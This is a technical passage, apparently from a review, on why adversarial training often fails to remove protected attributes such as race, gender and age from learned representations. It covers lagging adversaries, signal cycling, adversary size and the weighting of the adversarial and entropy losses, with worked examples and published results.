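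### An adversary that lags behind the encoder

Elazar and Goldberg's attacker had the same architecture as their adversary and trained on the same tweets, so the adversary could have represented any function the attacker learned. The attacker reached 56.0% accuracy, so the adversary's best response to that encoder was at least that accurate. The adversary was at 49.0%, which means it was not at its best response. This is the clearest evidence against treating a defeated adversary as proof of removal, because the gap can't be attributed to a stronger attacker.

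The usual training procedures give little reason to expect the adversary to be a best response to the current representation. The two networks either update in the same pass, as in gradient reversal, or take single steps in turn, as in Madras et al. In both cases, the adversary uses weights it learned on earlier versions of the representation.

Even a classifier trained on a frozen representation can stop far short of the best response. The jump from 50.00% to 85.18% on MaxEnt-ARL is an example, although Balunović and colleagues list it under attackers from outside the adversary's family. The successful attack relied on preprocessing such as standard scaling, which makes a function easier to learn but doesn't expand the set of functions the network can represent, so a larger adversary would not necessarily have done better.

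Two changes to training are meant to reduce the lag. One is to update the adversary more often than the encoder, as Paul and colleagues did. The other is to reinitialise the adversary with random weights, so that it learns the current representation from scratch, much as an attacker would. Reinitialisation also makes the adversary's score harder to interpret. Its accuracy is at chance immediately after a restart because it has learned nothing, and becomes informative only once it has had time to train.

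### Moving the information instead of removing it

An encoder can defeat the current adversary without removing any group information. Suppose the representation has two coordinates, h₁ and h₂. One carries the group signal, +1 for group A and −1 for group B, and the other is +1 or −1 at random. The adversary computes w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ and guesses group A if the result is positive. Suppose also that knowing the group helps slightly with the main task.

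At the start, the signal is in h₁ and h₂ is pure noise, so the adversary's best response is to put all its weight on h₁ and set w₂ = 0. The encoder's gradient for each coordinate is proportional to the adversary's weight on it. The reversed gradient therefore pushes the signal out of h₁ but has no effect on h₂, where the main task can restore the signal without penalty. Once the signal is in h₂, the adversary falls to chance. It then learns to use h₂, and the signal moves back to h₁ in the same way.

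| Stage | Signal in | Adversary uses | Adversary's accuracy | New attacker's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | h₁ | h₁ | 100% | 100% |
| Encoder moves the signal | h₂ | h₁ | 50% | 100% |
| Adversary follows | h₂ | h₂ | 100% | 100% |
| Encoder moves the signal back | h₁ | h₂ | 50% | 100% |
| Adversary follows | h₁ | h₁ | 100% | 100% |

The last row is the same as the first, so the cycle can continue indefinitely. Δ is 1 throughout. A new attacker trained on both coordinates of the current representation finds the signal wherever it is. Anyone who checked the adversary just after the encoder moved would see a score of 50% and might conclude that the signal had been removed.

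A larger adversary would not break this cycle. While the signal is in h₁, h₂ contains nothing to learn, so the best response of a network of any size is to ignore h₂. Kehrenberg, Bartlett and colleagues (2020), in *Null-sampling for Interpretable and Fair Representations*, note more generally that such cycles can arise "irrespective of the capacity of the adversary". They warn that the encoder may learn to evade the adversary instead of removing the information. Gupta and colleagues suspected the same of the methods they tested, whose encoders seemed to obscure gender without removing it.

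Cycling does not even require a second coordinate. Let the representation be the number g for one group and −g for the other, and let the adversary give the first group a probability of σ(w·h), where σ is the logistic function. Leave out the main task. With learning rate μ and s = σ(−wg), one gradient-reversal step is

- encoder: g ← g − λμs · w
- adversary: w ← w + μs · g

If g and w are both positive, the adversary is right every time and the encoder reduces g. When g reaches zero, w is still positive, so the encoder keeps reducing g and it becomes negative. The adversary is now wrong every time, so reversing its predictions would make them all correct. Its weight w falls and eventually becomes negative, and the process repeats with the signs reversed. Squaring and adding the two updates shows that each step multiplies g² + λw² by 1 + λμ²s². This factor is slightly above 1, so g and w circle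 the point where both are zero and drift slowly away from it. The adversary's accuracy averages about 50% over a cycle, but a new attacker would score 100% at almost any moment.

The same calculation suggests that a heavier adversarial weight has limits. Raising λ makes g and w circle faster but does not draw them inwards. A heavier weight is useful when the adversary is still above chance, as it was for race on the mention task. But it does not enlarge the adversary's family or bring the adversary closer to its best response, so it does not make any of the four premises hold.

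Kehrenberg and colleagues say that training the adversary to convergence before every encoder step does not prevent cycling. This is true in the two-coordinate example, where the adversary's score would correctly show the leak at every check but the encoder would keep moving the signal. In the one-coordinate example, with a little noise added to the representation, training to convergence would work, because w would always have the same sign as g and every small encoder step would shrink the signal. The results differ because the encoder in the two-coordinate example moves the whole signal in one jump. Real encoders take small steps in hundreds of dimensions and could behave in either way. Kehrenberg and colleagues discuss cycling in an appendix and report no experiment that isolates it, so how often it causes leakage in practice is uncertain.

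In Elazar and Goldberg's published training curves, the adversary's accuracy rose at first and then fluctuated around 50% for the rest of training, without the swings between 50% and 100% in the table. Random noise would produce this pattern, but so would an encoder with 300 coordinates that responds as soon as the adversary begins to gain on any of them. The curves therefore do not show which of the two occurred.

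Using an ensemble of adversaries is the most direct attempt to fix this problem. Elazar and Goldberg proposed it in the hope that each adversary would concentrate on a different aspect of the representation. In the two-coordinate example, with one adversary on h₁ and another on h₂, the encoder could not keep the signal in either coordinate undetected. This works only if the adversaries stay different. If both are at their best response, both put all their weight on whichever coordinate holds the signal, and the encoder can again use the other one. This may be why Kehrenberg and colleagues combined ensembles with random restarts, which keep the adversaries from all developing in the same way. They did so for coloured digits and photographs of faces, and found a single adversary sufficient for census records.

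### Failure where a perfect solution exists

It is tempting to blame leakage on the data. If the protected attribute is correlated with the main task, no encoder can hide one and fully preserve the other. Balunović and colleagues constructed a problem without that conflict. Their data are points in a plane, drawn from four Gaussian distributions, which are round clouds of points with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction:

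| Group | Centres of its two clouds |
|---|---|
| 0 | (−3, 3) and (3, 3) |
| 1 | (−3, −3) and (3, −3) |

The main-task label is 1 if a point's two coordinates have the same sign and 0 otherwise. In the raw data, the sign of the second coordinate nearly always identifies the group, positive for group 0 and negative for group 1. Half the points in each group have label 1, so a perfectly accurate classifier also satisfies demographic parity.

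The encoder receives both the point and its group, so it can solve the problem simply by leaving group 0 unchanged and multiplying both coordinates by −1 in group 1. The cloud at (−3, −3) moves to (3, 3), and the one at (3, −3) moves to (−3, 3). Both groups now have identical distributions, so Δ is 0 and no attacker can beat 50%. The label is still easy to predict, because in both groups it is 1 when the first coordinate is positive, except for the roughly 0.1% of points on the wrong side of the horizontal axis.

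Balunović and colleagues ran adversarial training on this problem 100 times, each with a different random seed, and measured how often the group could still be recovered. The results were unstable, and few runs came down to 50%. Their own method, which uses encoders whose Δ they can calculate, reached 50% reliably.

The failure occurred even though the conditions were favourable. The data had only two dimensions, the main task did not compete with fairness, and the encoder had access to each point's group, which a text encoder like Elazar and Goldberg's does not. Balunović and colleagues offer two explanations. The optimisation can get stuck at saddle points, where the gradients vanish although a better solution exists, and the adversary comes from a fixed family that may not include the best attacker. They did not vary these factors separately, so the experiment does not show how much each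 contributed. But it does show that the training procedure alone can cause leakage, and that one good run is weak evidence that the next will be good.

### Beyond the training data

Δ describes a population, such as all tweets of a certain kind, whereas the encoder learns to defeat the adversary on a finite set of examples. In principle, the encoder could hide the attribute in those examples but reveal it in others. The accuracies of Elazar and Goldberg's attackers imply that Δ was at least 0.24 for the training tweets and at least 0.19 for new ones, so their encoder leaked race in both. Poor generalisation may add to such a leak but cannot be its only cause.

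Each population also has its own Δ. Barrett and colleagues moved attackers from tweets to other kinds of text, where they mostly scored close to chance. But an attacker at 50% shows only that Δ is at least zero, so its failure, like the adversary's, does not prove that the information was removed.

None of the four remedies targets this premise, because they all change the adversary or its influence and leave the training examples unchanged. Training attackers on new data can test the premise, but no amount of data can rule out a better attacker that nobody has tried.

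## Larger adversaries

The simplest way to strengthen an adversary is to give it more capacity, usually by widening its hidden layer or adding layers. A larger adversary can represent patterns that a smaller one would miss, but it still has to learn them during training.

Three other factors are easy to confuse with the adversary's capacity. A larger attacker can detect more of the remaining information, which raises the measured leakage of an unchanged representation. The encoder's capacity limits how elaborately it can rearrange the protected attribute. How well the adversary is trained determines how close it comes to its best response, whatever its size. A clean test of a larger adversary keeps the encoder, the attacker and the training procedure the same.

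### What a hidden layer adds

Consider again two numbers, each +1 or −1, whose signs agree in group A and differ in group B, a pattern that a linear adversary misses. This is known as the exclusive-or problem, and two hidden units are enough to solve it:

u₁ = max(0, h₁ + h₂)
u₂ = max(0, −h₁ − h₂)
score = u₁ + u₂ − 1

| h₁ | h₂ | Group | u₁ | u₂ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | A | 2 | 0 | +1 |
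| −1 | −1 | A | 0 | 2 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | B | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | B | 0 | 0 | −1 |

If a positive score means group A, this network classifies every example correctly. Its gradient also gives the encoder a direction to move in. At (+1, +1), lowering either number lowers the score, so the reversed gradient pushes both numbers down, towards values that the adversary assigns to group B.

Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) found something similar with real data in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*. They took ready-made GloVe vectors for words labelled as male-biased or female-biased and altered the vectors to defeat a linear adversary. A linear attacker then scored only 54%, but a network with one hidden layer still scored 97%.

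A linear adversary is too weak, but most adversaries already have a hidden layer. The practical question is whether a larger adversary would help.

### Wider adversaries on tweets

Elazar and Goldberg widened their adversary's hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000 and kept the attacker's at 300. The representation has 300 dimensions, so the adversary's first layer grew from 90,000 weights to as many as 2.4 million. The table shows how many percentage points the attacker's accuracy is from 50%. The main task is sentiment in both race columns and mention detection in the other two.

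| Adversary's hidden units | Race | Gender | Age | Race, unbalanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 14.5 | 10.1 | 9.4 | 23.5 |
| 300 | 6.0 | 8.5 | 7.3 | 10.6 |
| 500 | 6.7 | 8.1 | 4.3 | 13.8 |
| 1,000 | 7.1 | 8.9 | 6.3 | 18.4 |
| 2,000 | 8.1 | 6.7 | 6.0 | 18.5 |
| 5,000 | 6.2 | 5.6 | 10.2 | 19.4 |
| 8,000 | 7.1 | 5.4 | 9.8 | 18.7 |

No larger adversary reduced the leakage of race. The 8,000-unit adversary did best for gender and the 500-unit adversary did best for age. For age, the two largest adversaries left slightly more leakage than training without an adversary. Main-task accuracy on the balanced data stayed within two points of its value at 300 units.

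The results were worst on the unbalanced data, in which race is correlated with sentiment. Every larger adversary left more leakage than the 300-unit one, and sentiment accuracy fell from 76.8% to between 70.5% and 74.8%. The correlation may explain part of the lost accuracy, because an adversary can use sentiment to predict race and so push the encoder to hide sentiment too. It would not explain the extra leakage, because the attacker was trained and tested on balanced data.

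Elazar and Goldberg also tried adversaries with more hidden layers, and larger adversaries combined with a heavier adversarial weight or with ensembles. They report no improvement from any of these, but give no figures.

### How much the differences mean

An attacker's accuracy near 50% on 10,000 independent tweets has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 10,000), or half a percentage point. The difference between two attackers' accuracies has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so a difference of less than about 1.4 points could easily be due to the choice of test tweets. Both attackers classify the same tweets, which probably makes this margin slightly smaller. On the balanced race data, only the 2,000-unit adversary differed from the 300-unit one by more than this, and it was worse.

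The margin should be wider for gender and age. The 10,000 tweets come from at most 436 people, an average of at least about 23 each, and an attacker that misclassifies one of a person's tweets is likely to misclassify others. If the attacker's errors on two tweets by the same person had a correlation of 0.1, the margin would grow from 1.4 points to about 2.5. The largest changes in the gender and age columns, about 3 points, would barely exceed it.

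None of this accounts for the randomness of training. Elazar and Goldberg give one figure for each size, apparently from a single run. Testing on more tweets would measure each encoder's leakage more precisely, but it would not show whether another encoder trained the same way would leak as much. The 100 runs by Balunović and colleagues, which differed only in random seed, suggest it might not.

Leakage probably varies by two or three points between runs whatever the adversary's size, in which case picking the best size afterwards mostly picks a lucky run. The three largest adversaries left the three lowest leakages for gender, which would happen by chance one time in 20 if size made no difference. But the two largest also left the two highest leakages for age, which would happen by chance one time in 15. Both sets of results use the same corpus and main task, and there is no obvious reason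 why size should help with one attribute and hurt with the other.

On the unbalanced data, however, four of the five larger adversaries left about 8 points more leakage than the 300-unit one, far more than sampling error could produce. The 300-unit run may have been unusually good, and repeating it with a few more seeds would have shown whether it was.

### Why extra capacity can fail

Even the 300-unit adversary could represent anything that Elazar and Goldberg's attacker learned, so the attacker did not succeed because the adversary lacked capacity. A wider adversary could still have helped by removing information that only a larger attacker would find, which this experiment did not measure, or by being easier to train, as wider networks often are.

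The second benefit did not appear reliably. The reported gaps between attacker and adversary probably compare distances from 50%. If so, the 5,000-unit adversary for age finished 0.6 points from chance while the 300-unit attacker found 10.2 points of leakage, so the adversary was at least 9.6 points short of its best response. For gender, the adversary of the same size finished 4.0 points from chance and the attacker found 5.6, a difference of only 1.6 points.

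Some patterns are within a network's capacity but very hard to learn. Suppose a representation contains twenty random signs, and the group depends on whether the number of positive signs is odd or even. A modest hidden layer can represent this rule, but any nineteen of the signs carry no information about the group, so gradient descent gets almost no signal to learn from. Making the network larger does not remove this difficulty, and an encoder that found such an arrangement could keep it.

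A very accurate adversary can also give the encoder too weak a signal. In the earlier training example, with representation h = 2 and the adversary's weight w = 0.5, the gradient was −0.13. At w = 5, the adversary gives the correct group a probability of 0.99995, and the gradient shrinks to about −0.0002. The encoder then learns least from the examples that leak most. This cannot explain Elazar and Goldberg's results, because their adversaries finished close to chance.

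Even a strong adversary is only one network, and the encoder may learn to defeat that particular network. In *Towards Privacy-Preserving Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2018) trained a filter for home-camera video, intended to let software recognise people's actions but not private details such as their identity. They warned that even with a single very strong adversary, the filter might "overfit the artifacts" of that model. They made a similar objection to an earlier system that altered shared photos to confuse one recognition model, arguing that switching to another model would probably defeat it and that people could still recognise the faces. They did not test their concern about overfitting, but it led them to try restarts and ensembles instead.

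More capacity in the encoder makes such evasion easier. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) tests a strong encoder with four hidden layers. Neural-network attackers with two hidden layers scored no better than chance on its representations, but a support vector machine, set to compare each new vector mainly with the closest training vectors, scored about 80%. After a further step compressed the representations, the neural networks did about as well as the support vector machine, so the information had been present before compression.

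For example, an encoder could map members of group A to the even numbers on a line and members of group B to the odd numbers. Any long stretch of the line then contains both groups in equal shares, so a network that draws only a few boundaries does little better than guessing. But a classifier that assigns each point the group of its nearest known example is right every time. Although the groups are interleaved, their distributions do not overlap, so the statistical distance Δ is still 1.

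### Protection against one kind of attacker

Ravfogel and colleagues used kernels to test a version of the idea that defeating a powerful classifier also defeats all weaker ones. A kernel measures how similar two vectors are, and each kernel corresponds to a set of features computed from a vector. A classifier that is linear in those features can draw curved boundaries in the original space. The researchers hoped to find one kernel whose features captured gender completely, so that removing gender from those features would remove it everywhere.

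For each kernel, they trained an adversary on the features and searched for the single direction whose removal most hurt its predictions. They then trained a network to alter the original word vectors to reproduce the effect of that removal. Before the alteration, an attacker using any of the kernels could predict gender with more than 99% accuracy. Afterwards, an attacker using the same kernel with the same settings averaged 59% for a polynomial kernel, 69% for a Gaussian kernel and 75% for a Laplace kernel.

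The protection did not carry over to most other nonlinear attackers. A network with one hidden layer predicted gender with 97% accuracy whichever kernel the researchers had used to remove it. A polynomial attacker scored 98% in every case, even when the removal had used a polynomial kernel with different settings. Three attackers stayed weak throughout: the linear one (54–65%), the sigmoid one (49%) and one that used an equal mix of all the kernels (49–64%). Removing gender with a combination of kernels gave no better protection than using a single kernel.

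This is because a more complicated classifier does not always include the simpler ones. The simplest quadratic kernel compares two vectors by the square of their dot product. For a representation (h₁, h₂), its features are h₁², h₂² and a multiple of h₁h₂. In the exclusive-or example, h₁h₂ is +1 for group A and −1 for group B, so a quadratic adversary identifies the group perfectly. Suppose instead that h₁ is +1 for group A and −1 for group B, while h₂ is a random sign. Both squares are always 1 and the product is random, so the quadratic adversary's features contain no information about the group, even though a linear attacker can identify it perfectly from h₁.

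Ravfogel and colleagues removed a single direction from finished vectors, whereas in adversarial debiasing the encoder is still training and can reorganise its whole representation. Their alterations were also mild. The correlation between the vectors' similarities and human judgements of word similarity was 0.400 before removal and at least 0.387 afterwards. A method that changed the vectors more might have protected them against more attackers. Even so, *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes removal with nonlinear adversaries as often incomplete and sometimes unstable.

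How much an attacker can recover from adversarially trained representations also depends on the attacker. Balunović and colleagues successfully attacked the method of Madras and colleagues with a larger network. For MaxEnt-ARL and Adversarial Forgetting, preprocessing the representation was enough for the attack to succeed, and it raised the attacker's accuracy on Adversarial Forgetting from 66.68% to 74.50%. Only the success of the larger network is evidence that an adversary was too small.

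Gupta and colleagues found a related effect on decisions, where a more capable classifier undid more of the fairness that adversarial training had achieved. They scored each method by how well it combined accurate income predictions with a small demographic parity gap, on a scale where 1 is best. The representations of Madras and colleagues scored 0.235 when the income classifier was a logistic regression, 0.155 when it was a network with one hidden layer, like the adversary, and 0.105 when it had two. Gupta and colleagues' own method, which uses no adversary, fell less, from 0.309 with logistic regression to 0.246 with the two-layer network.

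### When a larger attacker finds no more

If a larger attacker recovers no more than a small one, it is fairly safe to conclude that there is nothing more to find, provided the model was not trained to hide anything. *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2018) reports attackers of several sizes that predicted gender from an ordinary image-recognition model. Their scores ranged only from 68.8 with one layer to 71.0 with two, and a four-layer attacker scored 70.5. The information was apparently easy to reach without extra capacity.

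The conclusion is much less safe once a method has disguised the attribute. *FairNVT* (Tang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) adapted an image model to detect whether people in photographs were smiling, with gender as the protected attribute. The method uses noise instead of an adversary. The model produces one vector for the task and another for the protected attribute, adds random noise to the second, and joins the two into the final representation. An attacker recovered gender from this representation with a balanced accuracy of 51.7%. Attackers with three and ten hidden layers scored 50.8% and 51.1%. In a second experiment, with age as the protected attribute, the three scores were 53.2%, 53.3% and 53.6%.

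Tang and colleagues take this as a sign that the attribute is hard to recover, but another of their results contradicts that. An attacker given only the task vector predicted gender with 68.6% balanced accuracy and age with 60.4%. The task vector is half of the joined representation, so an attacker given both halves could do equally well by ignoring the noisy one. Even the ten-layer attacker failed to learn this, probably because the noise obscured the useful numbers during training. The 68.6% accuracy means that Δ for gender is at least about 0.37, whereas the attacks on the joined representation gave a lower bound of only 0.03.

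Changing the attacker's input raised its accuracy far more than changing its size. When Tang and colleagues averaged 50 noisy copies of the second vector, which cuts the noise by a factor of about seven, balanced accuracy rose to 92.3% for gender and 76.3% for age. These results show what someone could recover by running the same photograph through the model repeatedly, if the model drew fresh noise each time. They do not measure the leakage from a single representation, which contains less information than the average.

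## Heavier weight on the adversarial loss

Raising the adversarial weight λ is the easiest of the four remedies to apply because it changes only one number. A higher λ makes the encoder respond more strongly to whatever the adversary already detects, but it doesn't help the adversary detect more.

### What λ multiplies

Take a logistic adversary with weights w. It gives group 1 the probability p = σ(w·h), where h is the representation. The true group z is 1 or 0, and the adversary's loss is

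L = −z log p − (1 − z) log(1 − p)

The derivative of p with respect to the score w·h is p(1 − p). The derivative of L with respect to the score is therefore −z(1 − p) + (1 − z)p, which simplifies to p − z. The chain rule then gives both gradients:

- adversary's weights: (p − z)h
- encoder, after reversal: −λ(p − z)w

λ appears only in the encoder's gradient, which also contains w. In the earlier training example, with h = 2 and w = 0.5, the adversary's gradient was −0.13 before reversal. If w is only 0.01, p is 0.505 and the gradient shrinks to −0.005. Raising λ to 5 increases its size to 0.025, about a fifth of the size with w = 0.5 and λ = 1. If w is zero, changing λ has no effect.

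The adversarial loss does not push on group information in a direction that the adversary doesn't use, however large λ is, as in the two-coordinate example. An adversary with a hidden layer has no single w, but the gradient of its score at h has the same role.

A heavier weight helps when the adversary can predict the attribute but the main-task gradient opposes the adversarial gradient and is larger. In the same example, the main-task gradient was −0.20, so the encoder starts to hide the group only once the weight λ exceeds about 1.5. *Adversarial Debiasing for Unbiased Parameter Recovery* (2025) warns that if the weight is too low, the model only minimises its prediction error.

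*Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) shows how a heavier weight affects the adversary in models that predict whether a student will answer the next question correctly. At λ = 0.1, one model's adversary reached a loss of 0.666 on gender, where chance is 0.692. At λ = 1, the adversary's final loss was within 0.005 of chance. A heavier weight should have this effect, but the adversary's loss doesn't establish what an attacker could recover.

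### Learning rates and example weights

The adversary's learning rate, unlike λ, controls how fast the adversary follows changes in the encoder. Han and colleagues gave their adversaries a tenth of the main model's learning rate, while *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) gives the adversary five times the encoder's. The same λ could therefore have quite different effects in these two set-ups.

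*DISCO* (2025), a method for reducing bias in image models, treats loss weights as equivalent to separate learning rates. Its adversarial baseline has a separate step in which only the encoder unlearns the attribute. With plain gradient descent, doubling the loss in that step has the same effect as doubling the encoder's learning rate, but it leaves the adversary's learning rate unchanged.

The effect of setting λ = 0 also depends on where λ enters the code. In *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models* (2025), the adversary would keep learning and could serve as a monitor. In the ablation from *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026), a weight of zero disables the adversary.

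Reweighting the training examples is a different method from increasing the weight on the adversarial loss. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* tests it separately, multiplying the main-task loss for group g and label y by a weight proportional to P(g)P(y)/P(g, y). Suppose men wrote 80% of the happy tweets and women 80% of the sad ones, with equal numbers of each. A happy tweet by a man then gets weight 0.25/0.40 = 0.625, and one by a woman gets 0.25/0.10 = 2.5. This removes the correlation between group and label, but it can't hide group information that is present without that correlation. In Elazar and Goldberg's balanced data, every weight would equal 1, and race still leaked.

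### Six weights on the tweet data

Elazar and Goldberg tried six values of λ with their standard 300-unit adversary. The table gives leakage in percentage points, with main-task accuracy in brackets. The main task is sentiment prediction when the protected attribute is race, and mention detection when it is gender or age.

| λ | Race | Gender | Age | Race, unbalanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 14.5 (67.4) | 10.1 (77.5) | 9.4 (74.7) | 23.5 (79.5) |
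| 0.5 | 6.8 (63.9) | 7.8 (75.6) | 4.8 (73.1) | 15.5 (75.0) |
| 1.0 | 6.0 (64.7) | 8.5 (75.6) | 7.3 (72.5) | 10.6 (76.8) |
| 1.5 | 7.4 (64.9) | 4.9 (75.6) | 6.8 (72.5) | 18.2 (71.2) |
| 2.0 | 7.3 (64.2) | 7.2 (76.0) | 8.5 (72.1) | 12.1 (73.0) |
| 3.0 | 10.2 (65.8) | 6.4 (73.7) | 6.3 (72.5) | 12.0 (71.5) |
| 5.0 | – (50.0) | 6.5 (73.6) | 3.2 (69.0) | – (50.0) |

Two of these figures, gender at λ = 2 (−7.2) and age at λ = 3 (−6.3), have a minus sign in the published table. They indicate leakage just as positive figures would, because the attackers were right 42.8% and 43.7% of the time, and reversing their guesses would beat chance.

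No other weight gave less race leakage than λ = 1, which left 6.0 points. At λ = 3 leakage rose to 10.2 points, yet the adversary's final score was apparently only 0.1 points from chance, closer than at any other weight. Choosing λ by the adversary's score would therefore have selected the encoder with the most leakage of the five that trained successfully.

At λ = 5, sentiment accuracy stayed at 50% on both balanced and unbalanced data. The paper's text places the collapse above 5, but its tables show it at 5. Mention detection did not collapse at this weight, possibly because of how easy each task is relative to predicting the protected attribute. Race is easier to predict from these tweets than sentiment, with networks trained directly on each reaching 83.9% for race and 67.4% for sentiment, while mentions are easier to detect than gender or age. A reversed gradient multiplied by five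 could therefore overwhelm the sentiment signal but not the mention signal. Summing the losses of several adversaries raises the total weight in a similar way.

Gender leakage fell from 8.5 to 4.9 at λ = 1.5, with no loss of accuracy, but rose to 7.2 at λ = 2. Age leakage fell from 7.3 to 3.2 at λ = 5, but mention accuracy dropped from 72.5% to 69.0%. Halving λ from 1 to 0.5 also reduced age leakage, to 4.8, while accuracy rose slightly, so the improvement at λ = 5 is little evidence for heavier weights. These differences seem to reflect variation between single training runs as much as the effect of λ. The gender and age figures also come from few authors, which adds to the uncertainty.

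On the unbalanced data, every weight that trained successfully left less leakage than training without an adversary, but none left less than λ = 1. The leakage values (15.5, 10.6, 18.2, 12.1, 12.0) show no clear trend. As with the larger adversaries, the default run's low leakage may be due to chance.

Attackers also stayed above chance in a recommender system. *Unlearning Protected User Attributes in Recommendations with Adversarial Training* (2022) compared the adversary and the attacker over a range of λ. Without an adversary, a classifier could identify users' gender from their consumption histories with a balanced accuracy of about 0.71 on one data set and 0.72 on another. Adversarial training lowered these figures considerably, but not to the chance level of 0.5.

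### A smoother curve for fairness

Han and colleagues swept λ over a much wider range and averaged ten runs at each value, so their curve is better evidence than a set of single runs. They used one adversary and a dataset of tweets in which race was correlated with sentiment. As λ rose from 0.01 to about 1, the TPR and TNR gaps fell consistently and accuracy rose for both racial groups. They chose a λ of about 0.8. When λ was about 16 or higher, the model became more biased again.

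A difference in test sets probably explains why accuracy rose here, while Elazar and Goldberg lost 2.7 points on their own skewed data at λ = 1. Han and colleagues trained on skewed data but tested on balanced data, where using race to guess sentiment causes errors, so hiding race helps. Elazar and Goldberg probably measured sentiment on tweets with the same skew as the training set, where race is a useful clue.

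The two λ scales are not comparable either, because Han and colleagues kept a large pretrained encoder fixed and trained only two layers on top of it, with a slower adversary. They also report how fair the decisions are but not how much the representation leaks. Their sweep therefore doesn't contradict the tweet table above, since a moderate weight can make decisions fairer even where it fails to hide the attribute.

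### An adversary that is reliably wrong

Gradient reversal trains the encoder to lower the probability that the adversary assigns to the true group. The adversary's loss is 0.69 when that probability is 0.5, 4.6 when it is 0.01 and 6.9 when it is 0.001, and it has no upper limit. The encoder's objective therefore improves more when the adversary is confidently wrong than when it is uncertain. But with two groups, an adversary that is always wrong still identifies the group perfectly, because the true group is always the one it didn't pick.

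A large λ makes this state easier to reach. In the one-coordinate example, the representation is g for one group and −g for the other. With g = 0.5, w = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, one step lowers g by 0.04 at λ = 1, but by 0.60 at λ = 16, to −0.10. The larger step takes the adversary from classifying every example correctly to classifying every example incorrectly, while an attacker would score 100% both before and after it. Such overshooting might explain why Han and colleagues saw bias return at large weights, though they did not test for it.

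*Gradient Reversal Against Discrimination* (2018) describes an extreme version where a network learns the protected attribute well and then "throws the game" by reversing its correct prediction just before the output. Gradient reversal guards against this by training the adversary to predict the attribute correctly, but the protection depends on the adversary keeping up with changes in the shared layers. *Ethical Adversaries* (2020) warns that even with reversal, the shared layers can in the worst case end up at the "opposite optimum".

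### Rewarding uncertainty instead

Roy and Boddeti (2019), in *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations*, changed what the encoder is rewarded for. Their method is MaxEnt-ARL, which earlier sections met as a target of successful attacks. The adversary still learns to predict the true group, but the encoder maximises the entropy of its prediction:

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

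Entropy is highest at p = 0.5 and falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1, so the entropy loss gives the encoder no reward for a confidently wrong prediction. For the logistic adversary, the entropy loss pushes h by −λ(w·h)p(1 − p)w, while gradient reversal pushes it by λ(p − z)w. The table gives both pushes as multiples of w for λ = 1 and an example from group 1, with negative values lowering p.

| p | Gradient reversal | Entropy loss |
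|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.10 | −0.20 |
| 0.7 | −0.30 | −0.18 |
| 0.5 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.70 | +0.18 |
| 0.1 | −0.90 | +0.20 |

Gradient reversal gives the encoder the largest gradient when the adversary is already wrong. The entropy loss has zero gradient when the adversary's predicted probability for the correct class is 0.5, and below 0.5 it moves that probability back up. In the one-coordinate example, each step with the entropy loss multiplies g by 1 − λμp(1 − p)w², where μ is the learning rate. With small steps this factor lies between 0 and 1, so g shrinks towards zero instead of circling it. Roy and Boddeti found the same contrast in a toy model whose encoder, adversary and main-task classifier had one weight each. With the main-task weight fixed at zero, gradient reversal circled the solution, while the entropy loss converged to it.

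With more than two groups, gradient reversal and the entropy loss can also score predictions differently. Roy and Boddeti compare the predictions (0.33, 0.17, 0.50) and (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) when the first group is the true one. Both give the true group a probability of 0.33, so gradient reversal scores them equally, although the uneven prediction is more informative. The entropy loss scores the even one better. It also doesn't contain the group label z, so the encoder can learn from examples with no recorded group.

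The entropy loss did better in their experiments:

| Data | Protected attribute | Attacker, reversed cross-entropy | Attacker, entropy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Gaussian clouds | Colour | 70% | 63% |
| German credit records | Gender | 80.2% | 72.7% |
| Census records | Gender | 67.7% | 65.5% |
| Photographs of faces | Direction of light | 57% | 40.2% |

On the faces, identity recognition was 89% with either loss. The census result means little, because about two-thirds of the people in that data set are men, and an attacker that always guessed "man" would do about as well. Balunović and colleagues also later attacked this method's census representations far more successfully. Klein and Nabi (2025), in *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training*, list different attacker accuracies for the entropy loss, 80% on the credit records and 57% on the faces,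 which would erase its advantage there. They took these figures from earlier papers, so a copying error is more likely than a failed replication.

Klein and Nabi propose a variant called focal entropy, which gives more weight to confusion between similar classes, such as people who look alike. On an image dataset with 100 classes to hide, the attacker's accuracy was 16% with both focal and ordinary entropy, but focal entropy raised main-task accuracy from 71% to 82%.

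The form of the loss can therefore matter as well as its weight. *Learning Privacy Preserving Encodings through Adversarial Training* (2018) reached a similar conclusion with images, where retrained classifiers recovered much more after training with a standard adversarial loss than with a "flipped-label" loss. In *Privacy-Preserving Deep Action Recognition*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019) switched to entropy because of numerical instability and also got better results on video. But the entropy gradient, like the reversed gradient, is a multiple of w, so it cannot remove information that the adversary ignores.

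### Removing the conflict with the main task

A weight that is too small lets the main task undo the adversary's work. Zhang and colleagues addressed this with an extra term in the model's update. Write t for the gradient of the main-task loss and a for the gradient of the adversary's loss, both with respect to the model's weights. The model steps against

t − proj_a(t) − αa

where α is the adversarial weight and proj_a(t) is the part of t that lies along a. Subtracting it removes whatever the main task would have done to the adversary's loss.

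Suppose the main-task loss has gradient t = (3, 1), the adversary's loss has gradient a = (1, 0), and α = 0.1. Without the projection, the update subtracts t − αa = (2.9, 1) from the model's weights. To a first approximation, this lowers the adversary's loss by 2.9, which helps the adversary. The projection of t onto a is (3, 0), and removing it changes the subtracted vector to (−0.1, 1). The adversary's loss then rises by 0.1, while the main-task loss still falls by 0.7. Any positive α raises the adversary's loss when the projection is removed, but α would otherwise have to exceed 3.

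The formula also removes the projection when the main-task update would have increased the adversary's loss, which discards a useful part of that update. It protects only against the current adversary, so it would not stop the cycling in the two-coordinate example.

### Changing the weight during training

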